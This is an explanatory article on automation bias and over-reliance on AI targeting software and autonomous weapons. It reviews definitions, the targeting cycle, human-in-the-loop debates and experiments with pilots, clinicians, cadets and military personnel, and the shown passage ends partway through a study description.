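# Over-trust in machine judgement and the misuse of autonomous weapons

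## Autonomous weapons, targeting software and the human decision

Armed forces have used machines to help aim weapons since at least the bombsights of the Second World War. They now also use software, much of which relies on artificial intelligence (AI), to work out what to aim at. Some of this software sorts intelligence and proposes targets to an officer, and some runs inside a weapon and selects the target. The United States and other countries have policies under which people oversee the use of force. The worry about over-trust in machine judgement is that these people may stop judging for themselves while the oversight remains formally in place.

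The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects in development, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a public radio story on an audit by the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress. The auditors surveyed one official from each of ten projects, which included tools that identify targets automatically. Three of the officials did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system once troops were using it.

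### Two kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. It stores a target profile, which describes a target by its heat, shape, speed or movement, and compares this profile with what its sensors pick up (Outlook India, *Who Decides What Gets Hit*, 2026). None of this requires AI. Some people class landmines as autonomous weapons (Blanchard and Bruun, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025). The current debate is mostly about AI because AI could let weapons operate in cluttered, changing surroundings and target individual people.

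The exact definition of an autonomous weapon remains in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complained in July that no one could agree on what the term means. On 4 September a UN group of government experts adopted a report on three years of sessions (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). The report includes a characterization of these weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The June draft referred to systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* treats selection as the core of that phrase because it separates an autonomous weapon from software that informs a human choice and from a missile that flies to a target someone has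 already picked.

A Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026 shows how people and software can share a targeting decision. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, relaying a New York Times investigation, reports that operators sent a drone towards a gas station and that its onboard software selected the object to hit during the last stretch of the flight. Investigators believe the software was looking for propane tanks. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, three of whom died. Because the deaths resulted from this flight failure, the case illustrates the use of an autonomous weapon but is poor evidence about over-trust. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* also reports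 that, according to Ukraine's former defence minister, Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

An AI decision-support system, by contrast, analyses information and may flag relevant facts, forecast events such as an enemy's movements, or recommend targets or actions, which a person then accepts or rejects. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives a hypothetical example in which intelligence analysts ask the software to find and rank targets in an area. It combines intercepted messages between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by civilians nearby, and displays a ranked list with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. After learning that the target is about to move,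 the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in position. The new option involves a munition with a larger blast radius and comes with a revised estimate of harm. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer must then weigh the chance of losing the target against the added danger to civilians.

The best-known real system of this kind is the American Maven Smart System. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment* that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match, with twenty people, a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. In the 2026 war against Iran, US commanders reportedly received in minutes information that used to take hours or days.

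### The targeting cycle

Both kinds of system work inside the targeting cycle, the steps from gathering intelligence to approving, carrying out and assessing an attack. Military doctrines divide it up differently. Blanchard and Bruun condense several of them into four phases, and it helps to split the middle two so that the moment of approval stands by itself:

1. Commanders set the goals of the attacks. Software has little direct part here yet, although computer wargames may influence what commanders aim for.
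2. Analysts search the available intelligence for possible targets. Software reportedly does some of this already, for instance by flagging a person whose daily habits correlate with those of people already under suspicion.
3. Staff turn the candidates into a target list, match targets with weapons and estimate the harm to civilians. Software nominates and ranks targets, and one American start-up has advertised a chatbot that helps to choose the munition.
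4. A commander approves or rejects the attack. Software has no formal authority at this step, but it may have supplied the candidate, its place on the list and the estimate of harm.
5. Forces carry out the attack. Decision-support software can track the target: an Israeli system called "Where's Daddy?" reportedly used phone location data to alert operators when a chosen person reached a given place. Autonomous weapons act at this step only.
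6. Analysts assess the damage, sometimes with software that helps to estimate it, and the results feed into further attacks.

In real operations these steps can overlap or run in reverse, but the list shows a difference in how harm comes about. An autonomous weapon that wrongly marks a civilian as a combatant (a false positive) attacks unless something interrupts it, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software has no effect until a person believes the output and acts on it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support software, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute this to the presumption that software which only advises leaves human judgement intact.

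### How the line blurs

Military writers describe the human role with the image of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, can work either way. In manual mode the operator has to engage the target that the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode the system engages it independently, and a supervising operator can at most intervene. The hardware is the same in both cases, and Blanchard and Bruun conclude that what a system counts as can depend on its configuration, its rules of engagement and the command above it. (The drones over Zaporizhzhia emitted no radio traffic, so presumably nobody was on the loop either.)

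Habit can have much the same effect as the Patriot's switch. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, ten of which are false positives. A reviewer who catches eight of the ten allows two wrongful attacks, while one who approves everything allows all ten, as many as an autonomous weapon would carry out from the same list. The paperwork would still show a human decision in every case. This is rubber-stamping, which means approving a machine's output without the time, information or freedom to reject it. Blanchard and Bruun describe decision-support software used this way as a de facto autonomous weapon.

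The equivalence has limits, since an officer who has approved every recommendation could still refuse the next one, whereas no one can call off a strike by a drone without a radio link. Some experimental programmes narrow this difference further by connecting the software to fire control, so that it aims the weapon and leaves the operator even less to do between the recommendation and the shot. This is why campaigners demand "meaningful human control", which requires more than a person's presence.

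### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the software marks a farm truck as a missile launcher and the officer approves the strike. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, as when the software shows no civilians near the target and nobody looks for the clinic next door. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research, describes a civilian case that resembles the second kind. The automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground.

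The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. Calibrated trust lies between the two and matches how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand. Lee and See plot a person's trust against the machine's capability. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, over-trust above it and distrust below it. They add a second measure, resolution, for how finely a person's trust follows changes in capability. For example, targeting software might recognise tanks well in open desert and badly in a town. An officer who trusts it about equally in both places has poor resolution, and that trust may be right on average but too low in the desert and too high in the town.

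Lee and See also separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, because workload and time also matter. Their example is an operator who trusts a machine but has no time to switch it on. The reverse seems at least as relevant to targeting. An officer with a long list and little time may approve entries without trusting the software, and a better attitude towards the software would not help that officer much.

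All these terms describe people's behaviour in relation to the machine's accuracy, so a high approval rate proves little by itself. An officer who accepts 95 per cent of recommendations may be carefully reviewing a very good system's recommendations or approving a mediocre system's recommendations without checking them. Telling which requires knowing which recommendations were wrong and how the officer handled them.

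### Two meanings of "misuse"

Research on these problems predates the current wave of AI, and some of its terms are now misleading. In 1997 two American researchers, Parasuraman and Riley, classified the ways people deal with automation. Their four terms included "use", which meant voluntarily switching automation on or off, and "misuse", which meant relying on it too much and so monitoring it poorly or making bad decisions. "Disuse" meant neglecting or under-using automation, which they attributed mostly to false alarms. Designers of alarms often ignore how rare the target is. If one vehicle in a thousand is a missile launcher, a detector that finds every launcher and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other vehicles will raise about ten false alarms for each real one, and its operators may learn to ignore it.

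Their fourth word, "abuse", described designers and managers automating a task without properly considering the effect on human performance, so that the operator's job became a by-product of the machine. Abuse in this sense involved no ill will, but it could lead operators both to over-rely on automation and to neglect it. Military researchers, including Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), adopted some of these terms. *A Framework of Automation Use*, their US Army report, examines why operators over-use and under-use automated aids.

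People who work on AI safety usually take "misuse" to mean deliberate harmful use. The UN's disarmament research institute uses the word this way when it refers to the "misuse of AI by non-State armed groups", according to kolaking, in *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare*, a repost of a UN News item. In the 1997 sense, misuse is the mistake of an operator who means no harm but checks the machine too little. "Over-reliance" is the clearer name for that problem, and it leaves "misuse" free for deliberate harm.

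### The claim and its rival

Critics of targeting software argue that over-reliance turns human approval into a formality, which makes both error and deliberate misuse easier. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it": the approving officer sees a ranked list but not the cases the software left off it, and has little time to verify any entry independently. If the officer defers to the list, its errors become attacks. Automation bias has already caused harm outside war, from false legal accusations to deaths, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

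The step from error to misuse is more of an inference. A person who carefully reviews targets may refuse to approve an unlawful killing. If the reviewer approves everything, whoever controls the target list controls the attacks. That could be a superior who loosens the criteria for a target, or an enemy who corrupts the software's training data or feeds it false sensor readings. This reasoning explains how over-reliance could enable misuse, but over-reliance could be common and deliberate misuse still rare, so each part of the claim needs its own evidence.

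Others argue that people distrust machines too much, and that better machines save lives. They can point to 1988, when the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output in favour of their own mistaken judgement. Precision guidance has also let air forces hit targets with fewer sorties, and some commentators expect AI to improve estimates of civilian harm, for instance by mapping the infrastructure around a target.

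Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, adds that a human in the loop can give "a false sense of security" and may even cause accidents. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the US Navy tells the pilot to keep hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle of climb more reliably than an elite pilot. This example supports relying on the computer for launches more strongly than for targeting. A launch poses nearly the same physical problem every time, and everyone on deck sees within seconds whether the computer got it right. Judging whether a man in a house is a combatant is a different kind of problem, and after a strike there may be nobody left alive who knows whether the judgement was correct.

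The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Kahn ranks unmitigated automation bias first among the dangers of human-machine teams, and objects mainly to the idea that adding a human reviewer will fix it, when better testing, training and procedures might. The harder disagreement is empirical, and is about how often the people who review targets catch a machine's mistakes, compared with how often they overrule it when it is right.

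## Why people stop checking a machine that is usually right

People who work with a reliable machine tend to check it less over time. Psychologists have studied this habit mostly in cockpits, hospitals and university laboratories, and little of the early work involved weapons. But the habit can form wherever people use a machine that is usually right while they have other things to do, as they do in a busy targeting cell.

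### How attention moves away

Imagine an officer who reviews vehicles that software has marked as missile launchers. In the first week, the officer opens the imagery for every vehicle, and the software is right each time. The checks start to feel like wasted effort, so the officer shortens them and spends the time on radio traffic and the next strike. After a while, the officer treats the label as the evidence and glances at the picture only to confirm it. When the software then gives a farm truck the same label, the officer does not notice the wooden slats along its sides, even though they are in plain view.

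The standard account of this process is Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Complacency here means monitoring an automated system poorly, while automation bias appears in the decisions people make with an automated aid. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. An operator with several tasks gives less attention to the one that the machine seems to handle well. This habit reinforces itself, because an operator who rarely checks will rarely find the errors that would be a reason to check more often. An operator can also look at a reading that contradicts the machine without taking it in. Both experts and novices show these effects, and simple practice does not remove them. According to Romeo and Conti's review of recent experiments, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*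 (2025), researchers still disagree about whether complacency and bias are one phenomenon or two.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of the problem, distinguishes between weak and strong automation bias. People show the weak form when they follow the machine without consulting contrary evidence within easy reach, and the strong form when they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Wandering attention explains the weak form well, but it does less to explain an officer who sees the slats and approves the strike, assuming the computer must know better. That officer is deferring to the computer as an authority, and more time for the review would probably not help much.

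### The founding experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999, and *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students each sat at a simple flight simulator and used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. At the same time, they watched a set of gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, which happened 100 times in all. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them the gauges and map were always right but the aid was not. The aid stayed silent for six of the events, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted.

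Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it did not flag, while students without an aid missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 per cent of the time, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six wrong instructions.

People usually quote these figures, but the aid also helped a lot. The table gives the average number of events that students handled correctly.

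| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without the aid score 6.0 in the third row because they had no wrong instruction to follow. The aid prevented about eleven mistakes and caused about six, so the students did better with it overall. That conclusion treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the mistakes the aid caused had been nearly twice as bad as the ones it prevented, the students would have been better off without it.

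The students underrated the aid. It announced 94 per cent of events, but their average guess was about 81 per cent. They still relied on it too much, which is hard to explain if over-reliance comes from exaggerated faith in machines. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can mislead people about the causes of such errors and so about the remedies. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, which is one clue to the causes. The results only partly support the attention account, because students with the aid did no better at the joystick task, where one might expect their spare attention to have gone.

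Students earning course credit have little at stake, but professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all of them shut down an engine anyway, yet they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their answers make it harder to defend the shutdowns on the grounds that ignoring a real fire may be worse than losing an engine.

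### What the reviews found

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed studies from several fields with a focus on health care. They covered 74 papers and judged the effect "fairly robust and generic", according to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, an article on automated decisions in government. They also pooled trials comparing people given wrong automated advice with people given none, and found that the advice made a wrong decision 26 per cent more likely.

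This is a relative increase. Goddard's later thesis gives the raw counts: people made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54 per cent) when given wrong advice, and in 172 of 407 (42 per cent) when given none. Most of the errors would therefore probably have happened anyway, because the cases were hard. Counting only how often people agree with a wrong machine attributes all of these errors to the machine, and Romeo and Conti found that this is the most common measure in recent work. A better method is to record a person's decision before showing the advice, then see whether the person changes a right answer to a wrong one. In the four studies that measured this, it happened in 6 to 11 per cent of cases.

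Kahn and colleagues report that a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy swung between high and low. The attention account predicts this, because operators who regularly see a machine perform badly are reminded to check it. Goddard cites an aviation experiment suggesting that people become watchful enough for the bias to disappear when reliability falls below about 70 per cent. These findings mean that operators are most likely to miss the errors of a very good machine. They are not a reason to prefer a worse one, which would also produce more errors for operators to catch.

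Romeo and Conti reviewed evidence up to April 2025, covering 35 studies and 19,774 participants. They found that professional experience protects people from over-reliance better than anything else, though not completely. Trust also affects reliance, but in one dermatology study it accounted for at most 24 per cent of the variation in how much people relied on the machine. In another study, radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but still relied on it.

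Three of the studies found no automation bias. In one, people used an algorithm's scores to decide whether to end teachers' contracts, and they were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than a Dutch one. They followed the algorithm selectively, when it agreed with their prejudice. Someone reviewing targets could do the same, and the record would look just as if they had deferred to the software.

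### When checking pays

So far this sounds like a catalogue of human weakness, but checking less can be perfectly sensible. Suppose a machine is wrong in a share *p* of cases, an undetected error costs *L*, and a check costs *c* and always reveals an error. On average a check then saves *p* × *L*, so it pays only if

*p* × *L* > *c*

Say a check takes five minutes, and the reviewer considers an undetected error as bad as losing 100 minutes. If the machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time, each check saves ten minutes on average and is worth making. If the error rate falls to 1 per cent, each check saves only one minute on average but still takes five, so the reviewer is right to stop checking. Similarly, few people redo a calculator's sums by hand, and this is not considered a bias.

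Real checks miss some errors, and making the software more accurate can increase the number that go undetected. If a reviewer catches eight errors in ten and the software is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a check saves eight minutes on average. The reviewer therefore checks everything, and two wrong recommendations in every hundred get through. Engineers then improve the software until it is wrong only 4 per cent of the time. A check now saves only 3.2 minutes, so the reviewer stops checking, and four in every hundred get through, twice as many as before.

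By the reviewer's own accounting, this is still progress. A hundred cases used to take up 700 minutes, with 500 spent on checking and 200 lost to errors. Now they take up 400, all lost to errors. Whether this is real progress depends on whether it is fair to count each error as a loss of 100 minutes.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

That figure is far too low for targeting. The reviewer spends time on the check, but an error harms the people in the farm truck. If the reviewer counted a wrongful strike as equal to 10,000 lost minutes (still an absurdly small figure for a life), a perfect check would be worth making until the error rate fell below 0.05 per cent. The reviewer would then have to keep checking even as the software improved enough to make checking seem pointless.

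Armed forces can try to narrow this gap by holding reviewers accountable, so that they bear part of the loss. The evidence that this works is mixed. *Check the box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023) describes earlier flight simulations in which people who were responsible for their overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias. In the paper's own experiment, people selected job applicants with the help of AI. Romeo and Conti report that stressing responsibility had no significant effect on how thoroughly these people checked, but warning them about possible errors did. In terms of the rule, the warning raised people's estimate of *p*, while the appeal to responsibility apparently failed to raise their *L*. Sharing the job does not necessarily help either. Skitka compared pairs of students with students working alone and found no difference in either kind of error.

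The rule also fails when errors cluster. Suppose software makes 10,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, a check in the five-minute example saves one minute on average. If instead all 100 come from a batch of 200 that relied on an outdated map, a check within that batch saves an average of 50 minutes. It saves more in practice, because finding one error gives the reviewer a reason to suspect the rest. The rule misses this benefit because it treats every case separately. A reviewer who relies on the 1 per cent average will skip the whole batch. Someone who has stopped checking also has no direct way to learn that the error rate has risen, so the estimate that justified stopping can stay wrong for a long time.

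A similar problem arises when the machine is used in conditions unlike those in which people came to trust it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a diagnostic system that is usually reliable but then receives an image unlike those it was trained on. The system may confidently and wrongly predict a low risk of cancer, and a busy clinician may stop considering alternatives. According to a study that Romeo and Conti review, people also carry trust from one AI system to the next, although they seldom assume that one colleague is reliable because another was. If so, an officer may trust a new system because an older one was reliable.

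An experiment on mammograms reproduced this sequence quite closely. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 82.3 and 45.5 per cent for very experienced readers. Part of the drop reflects the loss of good advice, so the bias itself is smaller than the full drop. Even so, the very experienced readers got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

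### Workload, time and fluent text

Workload and time pressure mainly affect *c*, the burden of making a check. Five minutes spent on one target leave five fewer for the next, so *c* grows with the length of the queue. It also grows with the difficulty of the check. Lyell and Coiera concluded that the harder it is to verify a machine's output, the more people trust it without good reason, even when they have only one task. Omissions are especially hard to check for. An officer can test whether a marked vehicle is really a launcher by looking at one image, but has to search the whole area to find a launcher that the software missed.

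The experiments only partly support this. In one that Romeo and Conti review, people with less time for the final decision stuck more closely to the AI's suggestion, while people who had longer to study the problem beforehand relied more on their own judgement. On tasks that required spatial reasoning, however, people resisted the suggestions even when rushed. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe drugs with software that sometimes gave false alerts. The students accepted the false alerts in about 66 per cent of the simple scenarios and 52 per cent of the complex ones, and neither complexity nor interruptions had a clear effect on the bias. Goddard planned to test the effect of time pressure on doctors but had too few participants to do so. Reviewers probably check less when they are rushed, but they may well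 not check much even when they have time.

The early experiments used alarms, gauges and short commands. Current systems such as language models can also write paragraphs that give reasons, which could make over-reliance worse. Confident prose may lead a reader to underestimate the chance of error. It may also slow checking because, as Kahn and colleagues point out, AI errors now tend to be plausible falsehoods rather than obvious failures. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when they worked with a language model. The trial shows that the bias extends to such systems, but not that fluency causes it. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea plausible but reports no study that tested it directly. A direct test would give some people wrong advice as a bare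 label and others the same advice as a polished paragraph, then compare how many in each group followed it.

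## What experiments with soldiers and civilians have measured

Lawyers and ethicists who write about targeting software often assume that officers will defer to it. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Shereshevsky (2026) objects that they have repeated this so often, with so little evidence, that it could soon be accepted as fact. People are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high, as they are in an air strike.

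Only a few experiments have tested for over-trust in military decisions, and their results seem to contradict each other. In one, a robot gave random opinions about who was an enemy, and people who had disagreed with it usually changed their minds. In another, Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from a machine than when it came from a human. The results do conflict, but less than they seem to, because the researchers chose to count different things.

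### Friendly and enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. They learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by a few visible features. They practised five times with feedback, then classified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. After most answers they received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the experimenters described as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random, whatever the description.

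Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to overrate their understanding of it, and so to rely on it most. They combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. People at the bottom of the index changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent for people with middle scores and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpreted this as slight aversion to AI among people who knew least, automation bias among people who knew a little, and better calibration among the well informed.

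The curve is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because it includes every changed answer, even those changed from wrong to right. Someone who changes 25 per cent of their answers is not necessarily more biased than someone who changes 20 per cent. A smaller analysis in the same paper is more informative. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that improved the answer rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

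Many participants also had good reason to take advice. On average they identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance. People who got none right later changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for people with a perfect score, which seems fairly sensible. Participants changed their answers most often for a human when the adviser was supposedly well trained, but more often for an AI when the adviser was still in training, so they did not simply prefer machines.

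### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check every feature of the aircraft against a guide. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. The rates estimated with a statistical model in the same paper were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

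The two pairs of figures differ because they have different denominators. Kahn and colleagues got the lower pair by dividing by all the easier trials with AI advice (20 cases in 516 for the cadets and 143 in 1,592 for the civilians). The AI was right in about half of those trials, so there was no wrong advice to follow. The higher pair comes from a model that covers only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Halving the denominators alone gives 7.8 and 18.0 per cent, almost the same as the model's figures.

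Even the higher figures understate how easily wrong advice swayed people, because some had already given the wrong answer and had nothing to change. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time. If their first answers in the easier rounds were as good, they had about 200 chances to swap a right answer for a wrong one, and did so about 10 per cent of the time.

The cadets did better than the civilians on all of these measures. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and lessons about AI may be the reason, though they say they cannot prove it. Their model gives this explanation little support, because background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice, and the gap between cadets and civilians remained after the model adjusted for that background. The two groups also differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey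 in 2022, before AI chatbots became common, though Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. The cadets were volunteers from a compulsory course, and future officers may have taken an aircraft recognition test more seriously.

One result fits the training explanation better. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively trained, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The matched civilians hardly distinguished between trained and untrained advisers. Considering how well a system has been tested is a good habit for an officer, but in this experiment the description did not indicate whether the advice was right.

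### The 45 per cent who "rejected" good advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that the civilians rejected correct AI advice in 45.1 per cent of trials and the cadets in 44.4 per cent. They conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, but the figures do not establish this.

The problem is that Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. If a cadet correctly identified an enemy aircraft, learned that the AI agreed and kept the answer, that would count as failing to follow correct advice, and therefore as aversion.

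The published counts suggest that most of the trials classed as aversion were actually agreement. The AI gave the cadets right advice in about 258 of the 516 trials, and 229 trials were classed as aversion. If these had all been real refusals, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in at least 229 of about 258 trials, or nearly nine in ten. That is hard to believe of people who were right 77 per cent of the time in practice.

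A rough correction is to assume that the cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as in the practice rounds. About 199 of those answers would then already have matched the AI's correct advice. In the remaining 59 or so trials, the AI correctly contradicted the cadet, and in about 30 of these the cadet kept the first answer. Real refusals would therefore make up about 6 per cent of all trials. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the practice rounds had no time limit and so the cadets' later first answers were presumably worse.

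The same estimate leaves some room for aversion, because it implies that cadets kept a wrong answer about half the time when the AI correctly contradicted them, but gave up a right answer only about a tenth of the time. They may well have leaned towards their own judgement. But as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, keeping an answer can reflect confidence in oneself as much as distrust of the adviser. The near-identical figures for the two groups are no more informative, because the cadets did better in practice than the civilians, so more of their supposed aversion was probably agreement.

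### Simulated decisions to kill

A mistake in the aircraft task would not have killed anyone, even in the scenario participants were told to imagine. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) wanted participants to feel that lives were at stake. The researchers first showed them pictures of innocent civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike, according to *Study*, a summary from UC Merced, Holbrook's university.

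Each participant then completed twelve trials. In each trial, eight images appeared for about two-thirds of a second each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and the participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. Its opinions were random, and participants never found out whether any answer was right.

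In the first experiment, with 135 participants, people reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed. In 61.9 per cent of these cases, they also reversed the decision to fire or withdraw implied by their first answer. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed. Accuracy over all trials fell to about 63 per cent, because the robot agreed with people half the time and they then almost always kept their answers. UC Merced's figure of about 50 per cent for the accuracy of final choices fits only the trials with disagreement.

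Judging by the figures, people reversed about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones when the robot disagreed, so they had some sense of when they were mistaken. Those who kept their first answer had rated their confidence in it at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it. People who considered the robot more intelligent also reversed more often. A second experiment, with virtual robots of varying likeness to humans, again found that people reversed most of their decisions when the robot disagreed.

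Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, which is accurate given that the robot was no better than chance, but the participants could not know that. They were unsure of their memory and could not look at the symbol again, so deferring to a partner that seemed competent was not obviously foolish. The researchers also note that they did not design the task to resemble real military targeting. Their result is best read as a measure of how far people will defer when they are unsure and cannot check, even after the stakes have been impressed on them, including that a mistake could kill a child.

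### A replica of a real targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Shereshevsky wrote with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, comes closer to real targeting. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system that a military uses to choose targets, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Before the results were in, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* left open whether participants would defer to the AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because they worried about its limits and about who would be accountable.

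Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from targeting software, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky reports that the experiments found no evidence of automation bias, but adds that they are a single study with clear limitations. The Carnegie essay discusses the same study, so it is not independent evidence that people distrust targeting software.

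Explanations that showed users some of the basis for a recommendation narrowed the gap. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, a post on a security blog, these "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky makes the stronger claim that more detailed information eliminated the gap. A commenter on Schneier's post describes the explanations as three items of source data for each strike, provided only in the second experiment. If that is right, their apparent effect comes from comparing the two experiments, and other differences between them might have contributed.

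Soldiers who prefer human advice can still rely too much on machines. Suppose officers approve 80 per cent of the strikes that human analysts recommend and 70 per cent of those that software recommends. They trust the software less, but if only half of its recommendations are sound, they are still approving far too many of them. Comparing the two approval rates shows which source the officers prefer, but measuring automation bias also requires knowing how often the software is right.

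Explanations that lead officers to approve more of the software's recommendations are an improvement if most of the extra approvals are sound, but they replace aversion with over-reliance if they make bad recommendations equally persuasive. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. It is also unclear how much of the aversion should be removed. Extra suspicion of a machine that recommends a strike likely to kill many civilians may be a reasonable response to the machine's limits.

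### Labels that made no difference

Australian trainee officers showed no measurable tendency to defer to the machine or to resist it. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recruited 81 cadets and trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each participant controlled a simulated remote gun and watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger, who might be carrying a rifle, a camera or a phone, approached a friendly soldier. Participants were allowed to shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those image-recognition software produces, and some of those labels were wrong.

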